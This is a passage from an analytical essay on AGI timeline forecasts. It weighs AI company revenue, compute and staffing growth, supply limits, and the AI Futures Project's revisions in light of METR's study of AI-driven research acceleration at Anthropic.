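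Fifteen points a year implies tenfold annual revenue growth, which Anthropic had achieved for several years. Lifland and colleagues expected a slowdown and used a current growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year, which lengthens the wait in the example to 17 to 20 months. Their caution makes sense because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, and no company can keep gaining market share forever. The two companies' combined revenue grew only 4.7-fold in 2025.

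The summer of 2026 provides a small test. The best ECI score rose from about 162 in June to 166 in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, a four-point gain should add 85% to revenue, or 54% if it grows fivefold. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues each rose by just under 50% between the second and third quarters, which fits the lower figure better. However, a single quarter is weak evidence, and customers had little time to adopt a model released in September.

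Revenue can also change when capability doesn't. Even if models stopped improving, You and Bye expect sales to keep growing for a while through diffusion, the spread of existing AI to new customers, which they distinguish from progress. A price war could hold revenue down while AI got better. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers.

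Kokotajlo found that forecasts based on revenue, time horizons and coding uplift all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, which made him slightly more confident in it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three forecasts use the same model of how computing power and research produce progress, and the forecasters chose the thresholds by judgement.

### From sales to chips

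Revenue speeds up progress only if companies can turn it into computing power and research. The two largest AI companies are doing this from very different financial positions:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |

The Anthropic figures come from its stock market filing, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* takes OpenAI's figures from documents the company gave investors. The revenues are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its operating costs, while OpenAI spends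 about $2.09 for every dollar it earns and depends on investors for the rest.

Computing is the main expense. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 59% of its revenue, according to figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). It has also promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, under contracts that run as late as 2045. The company is counting on much higher revenue, because if most of that came due within ten years, the payments would average almost $90 billion a year, more than its current sales.

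Investors have given Anthropic enough money to keep spending for some time. It went public in November 2026 and also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) puts the combined proceeds at about $105 billion after fees. Anthropic already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and only about $70 billion of its commitments are due within a year. The private buyers included Google, Nvidia and other suppliers of chips or cloud computing. Anthropic will probably spend some of their money on their own products, so their investment is weaker evidence of confidence in AI than purchases by investors with nothing to sell to Anthropic.

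Revenue takes time to become computing capacity. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* (2026). When demand exceeded its capacity, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices, which was a main reason for its operating loss. At the usual lead time, revenue from September 2026 pays for capacity that arrives in late 2027 or early 2028. A surge in sales today can therefore hardly affect a forecast for mid-2027, unless it leads companies to buy short-term computing at these higher prices.

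Chip sales show how much computing power the money is buying across the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The world's total stock of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. That is slower than the historical growth of the largest training runs, about 4.2-fold a year, so the largest runs have been taking up a growing share of the world's chips. If both rates continued, a company using a tenth of the world's AI computing power for a training run would need all of it within five years:

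log 10 ÷ log(4.2 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 4.8 years

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that continued scaling would require total chip production to speed up. Yearly capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion, so this would take dramatic changes in the economy.

### Researchers add less than their numbers suggest

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, while its yearly revenue had grown about 13-fold. The Information put its staff at 300 in late 2023, which implies growth of about 2.8-fold a year since then, so hiring has stayed at roughly the same pace even though revenue growth sped up. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an earlier forum post, found that staff numbers were growing 2-fold a year at OpenAI and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind.

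These figures include salespeople, lawyers and other staff who do no research. They also overstate growth in the field as a whole, because companies hire from each other. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. A researcher who moves to the leading company may speed it up, but the total number of researchers stays the same. The number of machine-learning papers, a rough measure of the whole field, has grown about 1.4-fold a year, doubling about every two years.

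Competition for these people has made many of them rich. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 Anthropic employees, more than half the staff, could hold vested shares worth at least $1 million before tax, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. Another estimate is that 598 employees have at least $100 million each. Anthropic plans to use some of the money from its share offering to hire and keep staff. The offering could help or hurt retention, because employees who can sell their shares can also afford to leave.

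Doubling the number of researchers does not double the rate of progress. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI in which staff count for 67% of the input to research and computing power for experiments counts for 33%. In the long run, each 1% increase in the combined input makes methods about 0.95% more efficient. If OpenAI permanently doubled its staff but changed nothing else, its methods would eventually be this many times as efficient as otherwise:

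2^(0.95 × 0.67) ≈ 1.55

At the 3.5-fold yearly progress that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, this is worth about four months. Doubling computing power for both training and experiments helps more, because it enlarges the training run directly and also improves the methods:

2 × 2^(0.95 × 0.33) ≈ 2.5

In their calculation, growth in staff accounts for only about a tenth of the growth in time horizons. Staff have a large weight in the research formula, but headcount grows much more slowly than computing power.

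AI companies can also pay for AI agents that do some of their researchers' work. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. So computing power is becoming a partial substitute for staff, and a shortage of chips would limit research labor as well as computing.

### Why growth in computing power should slow around 2030

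In his review for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd expects current growth to continue until at least 2028 and then run into several limits at about the same time.

Capital is one limit on the growth of AI spending. If total AI spending started at $1 trillion a year and grew 2.5-fold annually, as training budgets have in the past, it would reach $39 trillion in four years, more than a third of today's world output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would need to borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the difference.

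Todd considers chips a harder limit. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for phones, so AI chips could grow quickly by taking over that capacity. They now use about half of it. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories, and those depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Todd estimates that even at full production ASML might allow chip output to grow only 20% a year from 2029. If each generation of chips also improved efficiency by 30% a year:

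1.2 × 1.3 ≈ 1.56

Computing power for AI would then grow by a little over 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold growth recently.

Electricity could also be a limit. At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40%. Todd doubts that electricity prices would stop the expansion, since electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI and companies could pay two or three times as much for it. But power stations take years to build and need permits and skilled workers.

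Enough revenue might loosen some of these limits. TSMC spent only about $150 billion on new capacity and equipment over the past five years, so an industry earning trillions could pay for a much faster expansion. But the new factories would not be ready immediately, so someone would have to order them years before the revenue arrived.

### What a slowdown does to the dates

Whitfill and colleagues made the most direct estimate of the delay. They assume that a model's time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, which is training computation C multiplied by the efficiency of methods A. Methods improve through experiments, which need computation E:

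Y = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

This is the same type of research equation as in GATE, with β in place of φ and computation for experiments as the only input, so in the long run methods improve λ ÷ β times as fast as that computation grows. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the total, and both computation and time horizons have grown at constant rates, the result is a simple rule:

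growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computation

Halving the growth in computation halves the growth in time horizons. The researchers checked part of this rule on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same methods but different amounts of computation. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplied the time horizon by a similar factor, though there were signs of smaller gains at the highest levels of computation.

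OpenAI's own spending projections have computation growing quickly until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. When the rule is applied to these projections, AI with a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI still has further to go when growth slows down. If the returns to computation fall, as the models suggest they might, both delays become longer.

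These dates are already out of date. Whitfill and colleagues used the old seven-month doubling time, and AI has since improved much faster. To apply their rule to current figures, suppose that the 80% time horizon was three hours in September 2026 and doubles every four months until the end of 2028. Growth in computation then drops from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, which lengthens the doubling time to about 11 months:

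| Target at 80% reliability | Fast growth continues | Computation slows after 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | August 2028 | August 2028 |
| One year | Late 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| Three years | May 2030 | Autumn 2032 |

On the faster trend, AI passes the one-month target before the slowdown begins, so the seven-year delay disappears. A slowdown matters most to forecasters who think AGI requires much more than present trends will deliver by 2028.

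The rule could underestimate or overestimate future progress. It doesn't account for AI doing its own research, which could keep progress going with fewer new chips. It also assumes that the recent four-month doubling came from growth in computation. If much of it was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, progress could slow before any chip shortage.

The evidence from Anthropic's recent models is mixed. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading explanation for Mythos's above-trend scores is a significantly larger pretraining run, which fits the rule. But METR ruled out growth in training computation as the reason for the company's overall acceleration. Both findings could fit the rule, because it also counts computation for experiments, and Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure more than quadrupled from the first nine months of 2025 to the same period of 2026. Some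 of that spending went to serving customers, so the figure doesn't show how fast research computation grew.

Todd's estimate is less precise. He thinks slower growth in computing power would make two years of progress take three to five years, and that a shortage of new researchers could make it take five to seven. When the AI Futures Project assumed slower growth in inputs, its forecast date moved back by only about a year. However, its milestone, a superhuman coder, is nearer than full AGI, and its model includes research automation.

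Because of these limits, Todd thinks the yearly chance of AGI arriving is highest while computing power and research staff are growing fastest, and that it falls substantially if AI has not begun to contribute to its own research by 2028–2032. He also expects researchers to keep finding new methods as long as both inputs keep growing. Very roughly, he gives a 40% chance of transformative AI within the next few years, 30% of a slower path that still reaches it before 2036, and 30% of other outcomes, including decades of more ordinary progress. He warns that these estimates can change by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

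### If investment collapses

Slower revenue growth can affect investment within weeks. CNA's *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown* reports that in October 2026, after Anthropic told investors about its third quarter, some began discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion they had expected. Shares and bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell sharply the next day amid worries about borrowing to pay for AI. These worries did not stop Anthropic's public offering from raising a record sum a month later.

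A real collapse could start if customers left or lenders pulled back. Five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and many customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic can't cancel some of its computing contracts (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*). Some of its suppliers also need outside financing to buy chips. Anthropic warns that if this financing dried up, suppliers might deliver the promised capacity late, in smaller amounts or not at all (quoted in Shetti and Basil, *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*), so Anthropic's own cash would not fully protect it.

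Todd expects that an economic crisis, a war over Taiwan or a severe regulatory crackdown would delay larger training runs by several years. He thinks such a delay, along with other obstacles, could push AGI into the late 2030s. A war could destroy most of TSMC's factories, but companies would still have the chips they had already installed.

The installed chips would soften a financial crash too. Take the world's AI computing power a year ago as 1. It is now 2.6, so companies added 1.6 in a year. If sales suddenly halved and stayed there for two years, they would add 0.8 each year and the total would reach 4.2. Measured in years of normal growth, this is:

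log(4.2 ÷ 2.6) ÷ log 2.6 ≈ 0.5

Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a two-year slump would produce half a year of normal progress, a delay of a year and a half. The estimate leaves out chips wearing out and depends on growth returning to its old rate afterwards. AI companies might do worse if they could no longer afford their share of the chips, or better if failing competitors had to sell their chips cheaply.

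Existing demand would probably help the industry recover. You and Bye argue that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models never improve again. Investors would then have a profitable business to return to, although they might spend less on research if they no longer expected AGI.

The timing of a crash matters as much as its depth. A crash that began in mid-2027 would have little effect on forecasts of automated coding for that year, because companies would already have most of the chips they need. If AGI is instead expected in the mid-2030s, the same crash would disrupt the years when most of the progress still has to be made.

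## From AI 2027 to the November 2026 update: forecasts built on automated research

A shortage of chips or investors would matter less if AI took over AI research. The AI Futures Project has built its forecasts around that possibility since April 2025, when it published *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research.

The story in AI 2027 gives each event a single date, while the forecast behind it spreads probability over many. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers had missed the supplements, which include separate forecasts of computation, timelines and takeoff (how fast AI improves once it automates research). The main milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a company would be if every coder were as good as its best one, worked 30 times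 faster and had 30 copies. With median settings, one version of the timelines model put this in January 2027 if longer time horizons became progressively easier to reach, and in September 2028 if they did not.

Lifland's own median was later still. According to the AI Futures Project, his version of the model gave December 2028, and he moved his personal estimate to 2030 to allow for errors he had not found. That is about three years later than the title *AI 2027* suggests.

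### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the old forecast in December 2025, simulates a leading AI company's progress in three stages. The first stage ends when AI can do all of the company's coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The forecaster sets how much effective compute this requires, originally by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In the simulation, slower growth in chips and staff delays the milestone, while AI that already helps with research brings it closer.

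In the second stage, AI catches up with people in research taste, which means setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding lets a company start its experiments sooner, but the experiments still need chips, so each further gain in coding helps less. With better taste, the company learns more from each experiment. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.

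After that, AI improves itself without human researchers. Whether this runs away depends partly on b, the length of each doubling of research speed relative to the previous one when only taste improves. If b is below 1, the doublings get shorter. The *AI 2027* model used about 0.7, while the new model's median case has 1.2. Suppose the first doubling takes three months:

b = 0.7: 3 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 10 months for all the doublings combined

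b = 1.2: 3 × (1.2¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 78 months for the first ten doublings

The three months are invented, and the first line ignores any limit on intelligence. In the full simulations, more chips and better coding also speed up progress. Even so, b was below 1 in only 38% of them, and below 0.7 in 17%. A runaway was therefore a serious possibility in December 2025 but not the central case.

### Chips and staff as fixed inputs

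The model leaves out the investment loop because it takes the company's chips and human staff from projections fixed in advance. Whether an Automated Coder arrives in 2027 or 2035 in a simulation, its success does not lead to any chips beyond those already projected. The August 2026 version can use revenue to estimate how capable AI must become, but it does not turn that revenue into a bigger computing budget.

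Lifland makes up for part of this by judgement. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could give a company more computing power. Mainly for that reason, he raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. (The group defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.)

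Leaving out the investment loop matters little for a forecast of 2027, because companies usually book computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It matters more for the later dates in the distribution. In August 2026, Lifland's 90th percentile for the Automated Coder was October 2070, and a boom or collapse in AI spending over those more than four decades could make any fixed projection badly wrong.

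### From a twofold to a twentyfold coding speed-up

In December 2025 Kokotajlo wanted to extrapolate coding uplift instead of time horizons but lacked the data. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had enough to try. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assumed that uplift minus one, the added speed, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

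(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings; 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

Here is what happens when one input changes:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
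| Target is 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The target matters least. This is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, where forecasters disagree about whether AI needs a horizon of a month or a century. But current uplift is hard to measure. The 1.2 estimate comes from a trial for which METR (2026) brought back ten developers from an earlier study and recruited 47 more. The results ranged from 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought they were too low because developers who expected the most help from AI were less willing to take part.

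The fourfold figure is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. METR (2026) had similar doubts about staff surveys when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing small samples, vague questions and the fact that people generally struggle to judge their own speed-up.

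A survey with inflated answers can still give the right growth rate if the exaggeration stays constant. Anthropic's surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. Uplift minus one had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues adjusted this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually far above the company's trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sensed slower growth.

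Code output was also rising quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the new code was as good and concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagreed.

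### Kokotajlo's argument about missing ideas

The model has no separate term for a paradigm shift. Kokotajlo discussed the possibility in his December 2025 commentary. He found most claims about the limits of current AI unconvincing because researchers had overcome one supposed barrier after another, but he took two limits seriously, the lack of learning on the job and poor data efficiency.

He then argued that neither weakness has to stop AI from automating AI research. A company could collect experience from all its deployed agents, which might make up for learning slowly from each example. It could also give agents huge files of notes, update their weights regularly and build new training tasks for whatever they do badly. He expected the missing paradigms to follow soon after such systems had sped up research dramatically.

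This argument is important because, if it is right, a missing paradigm barely changes the date of AGI.

The workarounds are most convincing for coding, where an agent can run a test and learn within minutes whether it succeeded. Research taste is harder to acquire that way. A company does few large training runs, and a good researcher learns a lot from each. An AI that needs thousands of examples might write all the code for an experiment and still be bad at choosing the next one. The difference between an Automated Coder and a SAR could then be data efficiency. In that case, the company couldn't rely on automated research to find the missing idea, because it would need that idea to automate research.

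"Soon" also depends on how much faster research becomes. In the earlier example with Davidson's formula, ten years of failure and a first-year chance of 1 in 20 left a 15% chance of finding a way for AI to learn on the job within the next five years. Multiplying the yearly number of trials gives:

1.7 times as many: 8.5 ÷ (20 + 10 + 7.5) ≈ 23% within five years

10 times as many: 50 ÷ (20 + 10 + 49) ≈ 63% within five years, or 26% within one

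Even if research went ten times faster, finding such an idea might take several years. Kokotajlo could reply that a SAR would speed up research much more than tenfold, or that companies are already close to finding one. He thought human-level continual learning might be only a few years away. But if the new method's advantage appears only at large scale, as the transformer's mostly did, testing candidates will take chips as well as researchers. His argument makes a long delay less likely but doesn't rule one out.

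### How the dates moved between April 2025 and August 2026

The new model moved the date for a superhuman coder back by five years, from January 2027 to December 2031, when the authors compared the two models at Lifland's median settings. They split the difference as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computation and staff | 1 year |
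| Computing power for experiments added as an input | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |

New evidence explains little of this shift. Slower-than-expected growth in 80% time horizons accounts for 0.6 years, and most of the rest comes from better modelling. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. But research gets harder as software improves, so a single doubling speeds up growth only temporarily. A programming error also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way.

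From then on, the dates moved earlier:

| Update | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change was mostly a response to evidence. New models from three companies had stayed on the fast time-horizon trend, and sales of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Part of the shift came from METR's new and better set of tasks, and part from Kokotajlo's judgement that a shorter time horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research sooner than it did.

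The August update mainly improved the forecasting methods, adding the uplift and revenue calculations, and moved the dates only slightly. The simulation now also required a company to train a new model before benefiting from better software, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

The authors also kept checking events against the *AI 2027* story. A self-assessment in February 2026 found progress at about two-thirds of the story's pace, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports. By August the estimate was 70–90%. A story that has coding automated about two years after publication, running at 65% speed, reaches that point after roughly three years:

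24 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 37 months, or spring 2028

That date was close to the one Kokotajlo gave in April 2026. It assumes that progress would keep lagging the forecast by a constant factor, but the factor changed within months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team conducted about 15 interviews and examined training data, headcount, AI usage and benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, but did not test those models itself. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI usage. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague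 without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. A recent Anthropic system card had estimated 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

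METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies among the test questions give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Taking other evidence into account, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

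With models from all developers included, the benchmark acceleration was only 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison unfair. Which explanation is right matters a lot for forecasting the industry from one company's data.

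Reasoning models are not an obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI found that they sped up progress from 2024, but METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so it already includes most of that faster growth. METR also confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This is the weakest number in the study, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR believed that causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became more important later.

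In informal Slack polls using emoji reactions, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Making one person faster also does little to speed up research when the next step is waiting for a training run.

AI was mostly assisting human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw early signs that this was changing. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

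Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Chan and Huamani report that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR noted that even people who saw all the evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way.

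A companion study illustrates how much the public version of a company's report can leave out. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. The private version estimated a speedup of just under two times, and Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

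### Why 1.7 was such a surprise

Five days after METR's study appeared, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A simple calculation from METR's figures gives nearly the same answer:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Replacing 1.9 with 1.4, the figure for all developers, gives about 1.3. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so this result is at the top of his range.

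If Greenblatt is roughly right that even a tenfold uplift for engineers speeds up overall progress by only about 70%, the twofold coding uplift that Kokotajlo assumed in August cannot explain METR's result. In that case, either coding uplift was far higher, AI was also helping with other parts of research, or METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI.

Less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance under Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group. Lifland and colleagues tried several changes to the model to explain the miss but reached no firm conclusion. The error is probably connected with their largest correction of December 2025, which greatly reduced the modeled benefit of partial automation. That correction fixed real mistakes, but the dates it produced now look less accurate than the earlier ones.

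There is a question about how far one uncertain study should move a forecast. Suppose the prior chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up was 4%, and METR's evidence was ten times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not:

odds: (4 ÷ 96) × 10 ≈ 0.42, or a 29% chance

If the evidence were fifty times as likely, the chance would be 68%. These ratios are invented, and the 4% came from a model that its authors never fully trusted, so METR's findings shouldn't be judged too strictly against it. But a forecaster who takes 1.7 as the true value skips this step and gets dates that are too early on average.

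### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues did not rely on the revised model alone. These are the dates they got for a SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
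| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software-only runaway | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

For the last row, the group kept its existing settings and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's result. The remaining simulations are unusual. In the median one, AI's research taste already equalled a median human researcher's in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI mostly assists. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the forecast dates became later, because growth up to November then looked less steep than in the typical remaining simulation.

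That pair of numbers still implies very rapid growth. Subtracting one from each, the speed-up went from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months:

log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.8 doublings, or one every 3.3 months

Another year at that rate would make progress nearly ten times as fast as without AI. This figure is extrapolated from two estimates, one of them very rough, so it is more useful for explaining why the authors were alarmed than for predicting 2027.

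The first row of the table may be the most persuasive because it still gives 2027 with no further acceleration from automation. The forecast therefore doesn't require a runaway loop, but it does assume that research taste will keep improving at the recent rate. That assumption is the one most vulnerable to a missing paradigm.

All the authors now think a SAR will likely arrive in 2027. Previously, Lifland's median was about 2030, and Kokotajlo gave even odds of arrival before 2029. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, at 35–65% before 2028. This was the largest move toward earlier dates in the series and the revision most clearly driven by evidence, from METR's study and elsewhere.

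The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August the group had stated the condition as developers going as fast as technically feasible. It is no longer a formality. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, though Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance:

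0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

With those invented numbers, a SAR in 2027 is likely under the stated condition but unlikely overall. A financial crash would not count as a deliberate slowdown, so the forecasters still have to allow for a crash when they project computing power.

### Google DeepMind's experience, and smaller revisions

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

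This is a reason not to use the share of AI-written code as a measure of the research loop. It also fits the smaller acceleration that METR found across all developers. But Google DeepMind's position became less clear after an interview published on November 29, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement, where AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Progress may have changed between the October report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something broader than the acceleration the report tried to measure. A general remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, and neither gives outsiders what METR had at Anthropic.

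Some forecasters moved less than the AI Futures Project. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He did not dispute METR's findings, but he thought people should have revised their dates months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described the same acceleration, and he worried that some were now overreacting.

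Ramez Naam doubts that the loop can sustain itself. In September 2026, before METR's study, he calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be about five to ten times stronger for that to happen. He still expected very rapid progress and warned that he could be wrong, as many forecasters had been. His later analysis of company data on real research tasks also suggests that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work, which is a problem for a study that measures acceleration mainly on well-specified tasks.

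Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree more about the years after 2027 than about 2027 itself. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of research while human researchers, money and chips keep growing, and that might be enough to produce a SAR. But if Naam is right, progress after a SAR would still depend on investors continuing to pay for new chips.

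## Forecasts that expect a new route to AGI

Nearly all the forecasts so far assume that some descendant of today's language models will become AGI. Several prominent researchers expect these models to fall short however much companies spend on them, as did most respondents to AAAI's survey. Forecasters who take that view seriously have to estimate when someone will find another method and how long it will take to build at full scale.

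The case for a new route is compatible with language models being useful. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble interviewed the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who agreed that today's models are useful and have a market but denied that they lead to human-level intelligence. (Gamble's firm has invested in LeCun's company.) The argument is that language models learn mainly from a record of what people have already worked out. They do well where that record is rich or where a computer can check the answer, but they need far more examples than people do, and they stop learning when training ends. If that is right, benchmark scores could stay on trend for years while models still lack abilities that benchmarks don't test, and a forecaster who extends the trend would get no warning.

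### LeCun and world models

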